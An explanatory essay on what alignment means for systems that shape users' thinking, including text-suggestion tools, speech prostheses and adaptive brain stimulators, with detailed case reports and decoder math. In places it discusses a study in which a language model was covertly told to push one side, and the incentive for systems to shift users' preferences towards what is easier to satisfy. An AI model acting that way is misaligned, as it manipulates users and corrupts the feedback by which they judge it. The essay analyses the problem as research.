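# What it means for an AI system to be aligned with a user whose thinking it shapes

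## The systems in question and the problem they raise

AI alignment is the study of how to make an AI system do what it should for the people it serves. Most work on the subject treats the system and the person as separate. The person wants something, the system acts, and the person judges the result. But the output of some systems enters a person's thinking, feeling, remembering or speaking as it happens, often before the person can inspect it. These *embedded systems* include implants that send electrical pulses into the brain, devices that turn brain signals into speech, programs that finish sentences, and aids that retrieve memories. When such a system helps form a person's wishes, it cannot simply take those wishes as its instructions.

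Sentence-finishing programs show the difficulty on a small scale. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short statement on whether social media is good or bad for society. As they wrote, a language model (a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words and can generate text from them) had put suggestions at the cursor whenever they paused for a second or two. One writer had meant to say that social media helps people with particular interests find each other, but had barely begun typing when a full suggestion appeared along roughly the same lines. Another said of such a moment, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

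A suggested sentence could be judged faithful to the writer by several standards. It might have to match the sentence the writer was about to produce. But that sentence did not exist yet, and a writer who stops to read the suggestion may never finish composing it, so nobody, including the writer, can check the match. It might be enough that the writer agrees with the suggestion on reading it. Or the right sentence might be the one the writer would have settled on after ten minutes' thought, or the one that would do the writer the most good. It might also have been more faithful to show nothing and let the writer finish thinking.

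This example is extreme because the researchers had instructed the model to take a side on the question and told the participants so only afterwards. But Bhat and colleagues argue that an assistant with no assigned side must also choose which framings, examples and arguments to present, and this seems hard to deny.

### Four kinds of system

The oldest of the four is the brain stimulator. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), implanted electrodes deliver electrical pulses to a chosen region of the brain. *Developing adaptive deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's* (Hannon, 2026) reports that clinicians have used DBS since the 1990s and that traditional devices send constant pulses, whether the patient is asleep, active or feeling a dose of medication wear off. A newer kind, called closed-loop or adaptive stimulation, records the brain's electrical rhythms and automatically adjusts the pulses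 to them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. In Parkinson's, both kinds are meant to restore movement, but some patients' moods and characters have also changed.

Speech prostheses are a form of brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that records brain activity and turns it into text, speech or commands. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one used by a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerves that control muscles. The system has electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting. A language model then works out the most likely sequence of words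 from a vocabulary of more than 125,000, and the words appear on a screen. He has used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, and has kept a full-time job.

He did so in a clinical trial, and speech prostheses remain experimental at the end of 2026. The American company Paradromics completed the first long-term implantation of its wireless speech device in June, and US law still limits that device to investigational use. Neuralink announced in late November that it had FDA approval to begin the first American pivotal trial of an implantable BCI, meant to let people with paralysis control digital devices. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this approval covers the trial, not the implant. China has gone further with a different kind of device, an implanted BCI that restores hand movement through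 external equipment but does not produce speech. Its regulator registered the device in March 2026, and Liu (2026) reports in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* that a patient in Shanghai received the first commercial implant in July.

Text-suggestion tools need no surgery and are already widely used. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, 3 billion people use Gmail. In January 2026 the company began offering them free one-click replies that "match how you write", starting with English speakers in the United States. An older Gmail feature, Smart Compose, completes sentences as users type. By default, Google tailors its suggestions to the way each user normally writes, though users can turn this off.

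Memory aids range from everyday software to experimental brain implants. Google's paying subscribers can now ask their inbox a question, such as which plumber gave them a quote last year, and get a written answer instead of a list of old messages. The program helps them remember by selecting the information and choosing how to word it. Implants that stimulate the brain to strengthen memory exist only in research.

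### What a system could be faithful to

Each possible answer to the question about the suggested sentence is a candidate *alignment target*, meaning whatever a system is supposed to be faithful to. When Google writes of matching how a person writes, the target is the person's existing style. Philosophers and engineers have proposed more ambitious targets, and a few terms recur in their proposals.

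A *preference* is a leaning towards one thing over another, such as pie over cake. A *second-order preference* is a preference about which preferences to have or act on. For example, a man may enjoy sending sharp replies to colleagues but wish he enjoyed it less. A tool that learned from his old emails would cater to his enjoyment despite that wish. *Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person. It can conflict with either kind of preference, since someone may want to work through the night and approve of wanting it, but be better off asleep.

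*Autonomy* means governing oneself by one's own reasons and values, which is different from merely feeling in control. Two employees may end up in the same pension plan, one after comparing the options and the other because the form came with a box already ticked. Neither felt any pressure, but only the first exercised much autonomy. People in clinical research also use the word in other senses, and Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, warns that a patient and an investigator may misunderstand each other because one means independence and the other self-determination. A patient who says that an implant gave her back her autonomy may mean that she can dress without help, which is a great benefit but doesn't show whether her decisions are still her own.

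A trait, desire or statement has *authenticity* when it is truly the person's own. Accounts differ on what this requires. On one account, which Richter takes from earlier work on assessing patients with brain devices, authenticity is continuity over time, meaning that the person can fit past, present and future states together into one self. The person can still be inconsistent. Richter's example is someone who recognises good arguments against eating meat and eats it anyway. That conflict is part of who the person is, so a system that resolved it, in either direction, would remove something authentic. A sudden passion unconnected to anything the person felt before, however, would look doubtful on this account, even if the person enjoyed it very much.

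### How an embedded system differs from an adviser

Embedded systems need special treatment because they tend to leave a person less freedom to decide what to do with advice than outside advisers usually do. People have always let friends, doctors and editors shape their thinking, and a persuasive friend can change a mind more thoroughly than an email program is likely to, but a person can usually consider that advice separately before acting on it.

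Part of that room is time to try the sentence first. A writer who goes to an editor has normally done so and can compare the two versions, whereas an inline suggestion can arrive before the writer has one. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a study of how to design writing tools, emphasizes whether the writer asked for help. Unsolicited help shifts control from the writer to the system, while help on request can preserve some sense of agency, although the writers in its evaluation still felt less ownership of the text than when they wrote unaided.

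Brain devices can shorten the interval much further. An adaptive stimulator is designed to adjust its pulses without anyone's input. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) expect that AI models trained on brain recordings could intervene within milliseconds and steer a choice before the person is aware of any influence. This is a forecast, and they make clear that current systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts without a good deal of cooperation and training from the user.

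An adviser is also visible, since a client knows that the lawyer said something and roughly what it was. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues studied could see every suggestion but did not notice that the suggestions were influencing them. They felt in full control because they could always edit or delete the text, but that ability protects only people who see something that needs changing. Implant users can usually see less, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that they cannot directly observe or check how a device interprets their neural signals. The speech prosthesis is more open than most because it displays the decoded words and lets the user correct them, although the steps between brain signal and word stay hidden.

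These systems may also change the judgement a person uses to evaluate them. Someone who suspects that they have received bad advice can sleep on it or ask a second person, and their judgement will be more or less the same as before. Someone deciding whether a stimulator is on the right setting has to consult their own mood, energy and sense of what matters, all of which the stimulation may have altered. A person checking a memory aid's summary relies on memories that earlier summaries may have helped to shape. It is also harder to get away from these systems. Richter observes that people can, at least to a degree, stop using most technology or put it away. A patient may be able to switch an implant off, but cannot easily reverse the surgery.

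These are differences of degree, and human advisers raise some of the same problems. Parents shape the judgement their children will later use to evaluate them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues model their proposals on the law's treatment of doctors and attorneys, who owe special duties of loyalty because their clients cannot easily monitor them. But people ordinarily protect themselves against bad advice by thinking it over before they decide. This assumes a gap between receiving an idea and adopting it, and with an embedded system that gap may be very narrow.

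### The circularity

So far the user's wishes might still be a fixed thing that the system serves well or badly. They stop being fixed once the system adapts to a user whom it also affects. Consider an email tool that works like this:

1. The tool analyses a woman's past messages and estimates how she likes to write and what she tends to say.
2. It displays suggestions that fit the estimate.
3. She accepts some, edits others and writes her own text around the rest. Over the months her habits move towards what she has been reading, and her opinions may move too, as experiments with slanted suggestions have found.
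4. The tool analyses her messages again, including the ones it helped to write, and revises its estimate of what she wants.

The cycle then repeats. Its first steps describe products already on the market. Google, for example, says its drafting tool can draw on a user's past emails, chats and stored files to reflect that person's style. Whether the later steps follow depends on how much people change and on whether a tool excludes sentences it wrote itself.

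Suppose the woman used to sign half her messages "Best" and half "Warmly". The tool has to suggest one, so it suggests "Best", and she often lets it stand. By the end of the year, three quarters of her messages close with "Best". The tool now has stronger evidence that she prefers it, and its predictions have become more accurate, which an engineer would normally count as progress. But the tool may have learned her taste, or she may have drifted towards its output, and the accuracy figure is the same in both cases. A sign-off matters little, but the same ambiguity arises when the suggestions concern how warmly to answer a relative or what to think about social media.

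People's preferences change all the time, including through teaching, so change alone is not a fault. What matters is the system's *influence*, the difference between how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed without it. If designers score a system by how well it satisfies preferences, it can do well by serving the preferences a person already has or by shifting them towards something easier to serve. This shift can happen without anyone intending it, and researchers have worked out the incentive in formal models. Telling the system to do what the user wants does not help, because it leaves open whether "the user" means the person before the influence or after it.

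Not every feedback loop in an embedded system works this way. An adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease responds to brain rhythms that its own pulses have just altered, but it tracks those rhythms as a sign of disease. The loop would involve the patient's wishes only if designers used a brain signal to stand for what the patient wants or how the patient would like to feel.

The speech prosthesis comes a little closer, because both the software and its user changed during use. Card and colleagues' software recalibrates itself continuously in the background to follow slow drifts in neural activity. Over the same period, its user stopped trying to voice his words and began mouthing them silently, which he found less tiring, and his speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. As far as the study shows, he changed how he produced words, not what he wanted to say, so this is a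 mild and probably benign case.

### Why satisfaction is not enough

User satisfaction is the natural test of whether a system serves its users, but people may accept its suggestions for several reasons. Fortune (2026) reports, from Google's internal data, that 70% of the enterprise users of its drafting tool took the suggestion they got. The tool may well often write what people were trying to say. Busy people may also accept a sentence because they see nothing wrong with it. Some of the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study said that judging a ready-made sentence took less effort than composing one. Among people who have used such a tool for a long time, their idea of what they were trying to say may also have changed.

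Satisfaction measures how well what a person gets matches what that person now wants. A system that can change both can produce a close match, and satisfaction alone won't show which one it changed. The problem is worse with an implant that affects mood, because its pulses may directly make the patient content, and a contented patient may be pleased with many things, including the device.

Users' reports still have some value as evidence. The man with the speech prosthesis rates each sentence after the system decodes it, and the researchers told him to mark a sentence correct only if it was exactly what he had tried to say, down to the difference between "cat" and "cats". His rating is good evidence because he had the sentence in mind before any words appeared on the screen, so he could compare the output with something it had not supplied. The writer who had barely begun typing when the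 suggestion appeared had much less to compare it with.

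## How brain stimulation changes mood, motives and character

Unlike the user of the speech prosthesis, a patient with a brain stimulator has nothing definite to check the result against, and judges it in a mood that the device may have helped to produce. How much this matters depends on what the stimulation does to people and how often. Doctors have described some striking cases, but it is harder to establish how common they are and whether the stimulation caused them.

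### Electrodes, settings and the people who choose them

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon guides thin leads into the brain and connects them to a pulse generator, usually below the collarbone. For Parkinson's disease, a common target is the subthalamic nucleus, which helps control movement. Its lower inner part also connects with circuits involved in emotion. Because the nucleus is so small, current meant to affect movement can easily reach areas with other functions, as Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025) point out in *Deep Brain Stimulation*. For obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to perform rituals, one target is the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuitry.

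Each lead has several metal contacts. A clinician chooses which to activate and then sets the voltage, the length of each pulse and the number of pulses per second. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which one setting was contact 2 at 2.6 volts, with 140 pulses per second, each lasting 60 millionths of a second. Activating a different contact moves the current up or down the lead, and a higher voltage spreads it further.

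Clinicians make these changes from outside the body with a portable programmer. In Parkinson's disease, they can often see within minutes whether a tremor has eased. OCD symptoms respond more slowly, and finding the best setting may take several months, according to de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2015) in *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*.

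Nobody knows exactly how the pulses work. An older theory is that they quieten the neurons around the electrode, much as a small injury would. Newer theories are that they break up abnormal rhythms and let whole circuits communicate more normally. The effect mostly ends when the current does, which is unusual among treatments that change the mind. Doctors can therefore turn the device off and see what happens to the patient's mood.

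### What an adaptive controller tracks

The adaptive devices now on sale for Parkinson's disease vary the strength of the current as follows:

1. The implanted lead records the combined electrical activity of nearby neurons.
2. The device measures the strength of one rhythm in the recording, usually beta activity, which cycles 13 to 30 times a second. *Adaptive vs. Conventional Deep Brain Stimulation* explains why engineers chose it: strong beta activity accompanies slowness and rigidity, and it changes as drugs or stimulation relieve them.
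3. The device compares that strength with one or two thresholds that a clinician has set.
4. It raises or lowers the current, within a minimum and a maximum that the clinician has also set.

With a single threshold, the controller responds quickly to bursts of beta activity lasting more than about half a second, according to *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review. With two thresholds, it raises the current when beta activity is above the upper one, lowers it when activity is below the lower one, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

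Bronte-Stewart and colleagues' *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the largest test so far. The trial enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on constant stimulation. Those who could tolerate both adaptive modes, one with a single threshold and one with two, spent 30 days in each without knowing which was which. Participants could then keep their chosen mode for another ten months. They kept a diary of the hours each day when their symptoms were well controlled and they had no troublesome involuntary movements, and this was the main measure. The goal was modest: a participant should lose fewer than two of these hours a day on adaptive stimulation, a limit the researchers chose after the fact. With two thresholds 91% of participants met the goal, and with one threshold 79% did. The comparison with constant stimulation was also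 unblinded, as *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* notes, so participants knew when they had switched to adaptive stimulation.

The trial's other measures were adverse events and the electrical energy delivered. Mood and judgement were not among the main outcomes, and the controller does not track them. A mood change could have been recorded as an adverse event, but only if somebody noticed and reported it. If a patient became euphoric while beta activity stayed between the thresholds, the controller would carry on as before. The only protection inside the loop is the maximum the clinician chose in advance.

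Adaptive stimulation could still disturb mood less. It is partly meant to avoid overtreatment and side effects such as hypomania, a milder form of mania, and the single-threshold mode in the trial used about 15% less energy than constant stimulation. But even if the current is lower on average, it could be high when it affects someone's mood.

In a smaller study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight patients did rate their well-being at home during two weeks of each kind of stimulation. As a group they felt better on the adaptive kind, and six chose to stay on it, although only three improved clearly when the researchers analysed each patient separately. The patients knew which kind they were getting, so expectation may explain part of the result. Even with blinding, their ratings would have risen if the adaptive setting had slightly lifted their mood without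 helping them move.

To treat a psychiatric illness this way, engineers would need a brain signal that tracks mood, and Sremic and colleagues say the search for one is still under way. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all of whom worked on adaptive stimulation. One imagined a device mistaking a patient's happiness at a family wedding for hypomania and turning itself down, so that the patient's depression or compulsions returned during the celebrations. Another said that an ideal device would turn itself down when a patient's mood rose "beyond where it is beneficial to the patient". This is a reasonable aim, but a brain recording can't show how much happiness is beneficial. Someone has to decide that before an engineer can look for a signal that marks the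 limit.

### A mood that rose and fell with the setting

Coutinho and colleagues report that about 4 to 15% of people who receive subthalamic stimulation for Parkinson's disease experience elevated mood. They use the term for periods of elation, irritability or agitation that follow an adjustment to the stimulation but don't meet the psychiatric definition of mania or hypomania. Their patient was a 73-year-old man with no psychiatric history, though a higher dose of his Parkinson's drugs had once caused hallucinations and hypersexuality. After surgeons implanted leads on both sides of his brain, he had three brief episodes, each after a clinician activated a contact low in the left subthalamic nucleus.

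The second case began at a clinic visit for worsening tremor. The man had been calm and rather quiet. Fifteen minutes after his stimulator was adjusted, he was agitated and talkative, clapping loudly, kicking and walking backwards during a test of his gait. He could not stop laughing, yet he denied feeling euphoric and did not recognise that he was being impulsive. A lower current calmed him in the clinic, but at home the impulsiveness continued, and in a restaurant he grabbed a waitress. He described himself as "doing things he wanted to do but also did not want to do". The problems ended when another neurologist changed the settings.

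Two weeks later his doctors repeated the changes one at a time and filmed the result. They tested him six hours after his morning medication, to limit its influence. On the mood questionnaire they used, a higher score means a worse mood.

| Setting | Mood score | Excitement (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual setting | 51 | 2–3 |
| Low contact on the right raised to 3.5 volts | 43 | 3–4 |
| Low contact on the left added at 2.5 volts | −4 | 5 |
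| Right contact reduced to 2.8 volts | −3 | 4 |
| Return to the usual setting | 46 | 3 |

When the left contact came on, the man immediately felt ecstatic, paced the room, squatted in a corner and grabbed a female examiner by the leg. This is about as direct as evidence from one person can be, because the change was immediate and stopped when the setting was changed. But the doctors had at first suspected the right side, and the man was so distressed that they never tested each side with the other switched off.

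His mood score on the questionnaire was at its best that afternoon when he grabbed the examiner. A device that chose the stimulation setting to get the best possible mood score would have kept him at that setting.

### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who, unlike that patient, could not go back to a setting that suited him. Three years after he began subthalamic stimulation for advanced Parkinson's disease, he entered hospital in a manic state. His behaviour was chaotic and grandiose, he had run up serious debts, and his doctors considered him mentally incompetent. A mood stabiliser did not help. Adjusting the stimulation restored his normal mood, insight and judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed.

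Leentjens returned to the case with two ethicists in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017). They recall that as the disease advanced, the range of currents that helped the patient move without disinhibiting him narrowed and eventually disappeared. He could then live in a nursing home, clear-headed and bedridden, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage daily tasks acceptably.

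The doctors judged him competent to decide only when he was not being stimulated, so he made the choice with the stimulation off. He chose stimulation and the ward, and then entered the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal committal.

The man was lucid, not manic, when he chose, and his wish to get out of bed needs no special explanation. The case is hard because he would live with the decision in a state in which his doctors would not consider him competent to review it. If he later said on the ward that he was content, his doctors could learn little from this about whether he had chosen well, since mania would be expected to make him content. Turning the stimulation off restored his judgement, but he then had to choose while the disease confined him to bed, which also put pressure on his choice.

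### Asking for more

The Dutch patient accepted mania in order to be able to move. Other patients have wanted the change of mood for its own sake. In *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins discuss one who asked for a higher setting to feel happier. The request is difficult because it isn't obviously confused. Doctors prescribe drugs to make unhappy people happier, and few people would refuse a little extra cheerfulness if it had no drawbacks. But a device that simply followed the patient's present wish would raise the setting, the patient would then make the next request in the mood it had just raised, and there would be no rule for when to stop.

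In an older case, Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode for chronic pain who could operate the stimulator herself. She came to use it compulsively, neglecting her own care and her family. Each time she used it, she was in some sense doing what she wanted at that moment, but it is very doubtful that she wanted the pattern as a whole.

Some trials guard against this by letting patients turn the device on or off but not adjust its strength. One of the researchers whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed called this "a wise precaution" where the electrode stimulates the reward system. But it also gives patients less control over their treatment. Leentjens and colleagues point out that someone who takes a drug can always cut the dose or stop, whatever the doctor advises, while someone with a stimulator depends largely on the doctor for its settings. More than half of the researchers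 in the interviews worried about patients' autonomy and control, and one suggested a compromise in which the device would alert patients before adjusting itself and let them override it. That might work well for involuntary movements, which a patient can see, but it would work less well for moods, which a patient may not recognize. Coutinho and colleagues' patient, for example, laughed uncontrollably but denied that he was euphoric.

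Some patients find stimulation disturbing. Two remarks by Parkinson's patients, "I feel like a robot" and "I feel like an electric doll", have become well known in the ethical debate. Richter quotes them from a 2006 report by Schüpbach and colleagues, whose title raises the question of whether surgery had left a distressed mind in a repaired body. Some philosophers treat such remarks as evidence that direct manipulation of the brain was replacing the patients' own intentions. Richter adds that people can feel this estrangement only if there is still a self that stands back from what is happening. That seems right, but it is worrying, because patients who complain of feeling like a doll still have the distance they need to judge the device, while a patient whose standards had shifted along with their mood might not complain at all.

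### Eighteen patients with OCD

Journals publish single cases because they are unusual. De Haan and colleagues wanted to know what patients experience more generally, beyond the symptoms that psychiatric questionnaires measure. They held long interviews with 18 people who had received stimulation of the nucleus accumbens for severe OCD at one Amsterdam hospital. The interviews took place 6 to 91 months after surgery. Eleven of the 18 had responded to the treatment by the usual measure, a fall of at least 35% in their symptom score.

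Seven people had hypomanic phases of about two days, usually after an increase in voltage. Most enjoyed them and wished they had lasted longer, though two found their energy and high spirits a bit too much. Five reported a stronger libido. Three saw this as the return of a natural desire that their illness had suppressed, while the other two felt that it was not normal and did not fit them. The same kind of change, from stimulating the same part of the brain, was a recovery to some people and an intrusion to others, so the size of the change and the site of the electrode don't determine which it is.

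Many of the other changes lasted, and most were welcome. Thirteen participants dared to make plans and do things again, 14 took more interest in the world around them, and 14 felt freer. They also became more outspoken. One man had always accepted whatever work his employer gave him because he was terrified of losing his job. After the operation he refused an assignment and was surprised that he was not afraid. He spoke of an Adrian 1 before the operation and an Adrian 2 after it, and said Adrian 2 had been very difficult for his wife and children. Several others said their partners were much less enthusiastic about the changes than they were themselves. Three participants had become more aggressive, mainly in traffic, and did not realise it until other people told them.

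Many participants did not worry much about how they had changed, even when the changes were unwelcome. One man had become sloppy and, to his own and his family's surprise, did not care. The treatment is meant to reduce worry, but worrying about a change is one way people notice that something has gone wrong. A treatment that relieves worry in general may also relieve some that was useful, which bears on whether patients can assess the device.

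These numbers are counts of what 18 people said and shouldn't be read as rates, because the researchers chose participants to get as wide a variety of experiences as possible, and therapists sometimes recommended patients because their experiences were unusual. The study also had no control group, and De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that any treatment that relieved as much anxiety would probably bring about several of the same changes. They suggest that the speed of the changes is unique to stimulation, since a family may have only days to get used to a different person.

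### How common the changes are, and what causes them

In 2018 Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen argued that ethicists had relied far too heavily on evidence of this kind to claim that deep brain stimulation changes personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy and the self. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, a reply by Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), summarizes their criticism fairly. Only 12.5% of first-hand studies gave significant evidence of a link between stimulation and such changes. The eight studies that had investigated the question all lacked a control group, and case reports are weak evidence about causes. Gilbert and colleagues worried that speculation might frighten people away from an operation that could help them.

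Writing on the ethics of brain stimulation is still mostly reviews and opinion. In *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025) reviewed 77 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the ethics of stimulating the brain for psychiatric and related disorders. They classed 65 as reviews, commentaries or other opinion, 10 as interview studies and only 2 as original work with quantitative data.

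Pugh and colleagues, some of whom had written the kind of paper being criticized, concede that personality changes are relatively rare, and that philosophers have probably discussed them so much because they are philosophically interesting. But the two sides are not counting the same thing. The figure of 4 to 15% for elevated mood after subthalamic stimulation covers episodes that usually end when the stimulator's settings are changed, so it is little guide to how often character changes lastingly. A study that groups six concepts under one heading also cannot produce a single meaningful rate for all of them.

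When a patient is different after surgery, there are at least four possible causes, and often more than one is responsible.

The current is the most obvious cause, and Coutinho and colleagues' filmed test is good evidence that it can be enough. Changes in medication are easier to overlook. Doctors usually cut the dose of Parkinson's drugs once stimulation is working. In *Five-Year Outcomes from Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus* (2025), the average reduction after one year was 28%. The man in the filmed test was taking 89% less. These drugs can cause impulsive behaviour, so reducing them may improve a patient's conduct. Mednet's *DBS bij patiënten met Parkinson en gedragsproblemen* reports that in EARLYSTIM, a randomised trial in people with early motor complications, stimulation also reduced the behavioural side effects of medication. For some patients, surgery may therefore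 end a change of character that a drug had caused.

The disease also continues to advance, and it can affect thinking and mood on its own. Finally, relief from the illness would itself change most people, since someone who no longer spends all day on rituals has time for other people and less need to depend on them. Gilbert and colleagues stressed that patients may struggle to fit back into their social lives, or that psychiatric symptoms masked by the main illness may emerge. Schüpbach and colleagues had themselves favoured this sort of explanation. The "electric doll" is therefore weaker evidence for a direct effect of the current than its fame suggests.

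Gilbert and colleagues asked for studies with proper control groups. Pugh and colleagues answer that such studies may still fail to show whether personality changes because of the current itself or because of the relief it brings. Suppose researchers examine the same patients with stimulation on and off. If personality changes while the current is on but the illness does not improve, the current is the likely cause. If the illness improves and personality stays the same, then relief does not always change personality. But symptoms and personality often change together when the current is on, and the personality change disappears when it is off, which fits both explanations equally well.

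To tell them apart, researchers would need a comparison group that had improved just as much, from the same starting point, without stimulation. Such patients are scarce, because doctors generally offer stimulation when other treatments have failed. Pugh and colleagues also doubt that running such a trial just to answer this question would be ethical, given the risks of the surgery.

They also argue that the question matters less than it seems, since a troubling change of personality is troubling however it came about. This is persuasive when deciding whether to operate on someone who has no good alternative, but less so when deciding how to set the device. If a man's new recklessness comes from current that has spread into the wrong part of the nucleus, a clinician may be able to move the current and keep the benefit. If it comes from being able to walk again, only a setting that makes him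 ill again will remove it.

Pugh and colleagues describe how researchers could study this part of the problem using newer leads that can steer current in a chosen direction. By moving the current, researchers can check whether symptoms and personality respond separately. Parkinson Vereniging's information for prospective participants, *Proefpersoneninformatie Apathie bij DBS*, describes a Dutch study that takes a similar approach to apathy. The study compares stimulation of the upper and lower parts of the subthalamic nucleus in the same patients, without telling them or their doctors which part is being stimulated.

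### When approval is an effect of the setting

In some patients, stimulation can clearly alter the judgement they use to assess the device. This matters more to the question of what a stimulator should be faithful to than how many patients change. Leentjens and colleagues say that the ethically relevant question is whether patients experience a change in themselves as disruptive or liberating. That is sensible advice for a doctor inclined to find every change alarming. But it would be unsafe to have the device aim for changes that patients find liberating, because the current that caused a change may also be why the patient finds it liberating.

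Stimulation can also lower mood. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient, Ruth, whose stimulator steadies her movements but makes her mood worse. She has bowel cancer and must choose between a simple operation that would make her more comfortable and a harder one that might remove the tumour. She fully understands her options when the device is on, but turns down the harder operation, which she feels able to face when the device is off. She is legally competent both times, so a test of competence would not reveal that the device had affected her choice.

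The way stimulation works makes such an influence easy to miss. Pugh and colleagues compare it with taking pills. A person on medication decides every day, if only out of habit, whether to take the next dose, and often does so when the last one has partly worn off. Stimulation continues unless someone stops it. Patients therefore tend to decide about their treatment while receiving it, and may seldom find out what they would think without it.

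Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors ask patients for their treatment preferences twice, once with the device on and once with it off. Doctors could then treat matching answers as free of the stimulation's influence. This check is simple and often good, but it has limits. The effects of stimulation may take a few hours to fade, and small long-term changes in the brain may not fade at all, so matching answers could both reflect years of treatment. For some patients, switching the device off brings on severe symptoms, which also distort judgement. An adaptive device's current rises and falls through the day, so "on" is not a single condition. When the two answers differ, as Ruth's do, the check doesn't show which one to follow.

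Another option is to ask the family. Relatives notice things that patients miss, such as the aggression in traffic, but they have interests of their own. Shaw and colleagues describe a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome who was pleased to feel more normal after surgery, while her family was concerned about changes in her political and religious views. A husband whose wife never used to argue may sincerely report that she is not herself when she starts to.

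A target that relies on a patient's approval therefore has to specify the stimulation setting at which the approval counts, and justify that choice without appealing to the patient's satisfaction with it. Which of the patient's selves should decide is a separate dispute. Patients' reports are still useful evidence, though some deserve more weight than others. The two people who found their stronger libido alien, and the two who thought their high spirits excessive, made those judgements while they were living with the stimulation. When stimulation pushes someone towards contentment, a complaint about it is better evidence than praise, because the patient has complained despite that push.

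## How speech prostheses mix a person's intention with a model's predictions

A speech prosthesis does not alter its user's mood, so the user can judge its output with a mind the device has not changed. The difficulty is that the words do not come only from the user. A brain recording is usually too noisy to show which sentence a person was attempting, so the device combines it with a language model's estimate of what people tend to say. Engineers decide how much each one counts toward the sentence on the screen.

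### From an attempt to speak to a finished sentence

In the home system that Card and colleagues built for a man with ALS, language models come in at two points:

1. As he mouths a sentence, a neural network converts his brain activity into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English and for silence.
2. A simple language model, which holds statistics about short runs of words, uses these probabilities to assemble likely sentences.
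3. When he stops, a large language model scores the leading candidates again and the device displays the winner, typically within two seconds.
4. He can correct the sentence, paste it into an email or have a synthetic voice read it aloud. The researchers modelled the voice on his own before the disease.

These systems have improved quickly. Willett and colleagues' *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023) reported the first successful decoder with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Its error rate was 23.8% of words. With a vocabulary of the same size, the home system gets fewer than 1% of words wrong when its user voices sentences from a screen. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) cites evidence that much of the progress on the field's standard benchmark came from language modelling rather than better reading of the brain. Some researchers are now trying to turn brain activity directly into sound.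 This could preserve intonation, and would in principle leave less room for a language model to choose the words.

### How much the prediction counts

Decoders of this kind rank candidate sentences by some version of the rule below. *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives a closely related form.

score of a sentence ∝ P(signal given sentence) × P(sentence)^w

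The first term is how probable the recording would be if the person were attempting that sentence. The second, called the prior, is how probable the sentence is before anyone looks at the recording. The prior comes from the language model, which engineers often build from large collections of web pages. The weight *w* sets how much the prior counts, and at zero it doesn't count at all. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the device scales the candidates' scores to add up to 1 and can then treat them as probabilities.

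In an invented example, a man visiting a farm tries to say "I'd like to see the goats". The likelihood of the recording is 0.6 for that sentence and 0.4 for "I'd like to see the notes". People ask to see notes far more often than goats, so the priors are 0.10 for notes and 0.02 for goats.

| Candidate | Signal likelihood | Prior | Probability at w = 1 | Probability at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
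| "…the goats" (intended) | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| "…the notes" | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

With a weight of 1, the scores are 0.012 for goats and 0.040 for notes, so the device displays the wrong sentence with a probability of about 0.77. With a weight of 0.2, the intended sentence scores slightly higher. The two scores are equal at a weight of about 0.25.

A low weight can also misrepresent the speaker. Suppose that on another day the man does want the notes, but noise makes the recording fit "goats" better, with exactly the same two likelihoods as before. At a weight of 0.2 the device displays "goats", a decoding error that a weight of 1 would have prevented. Because the device has the same numbers on both days, any single weight produces the same word on both and is wrong on at least one. If the probabilities are accurate, a recording like this one comes from a request for notes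 more than three times as often as from a request for goats. The higher weight therefore makes fewer mistakes overall, but its mistakes fall on the unusual things a person says.

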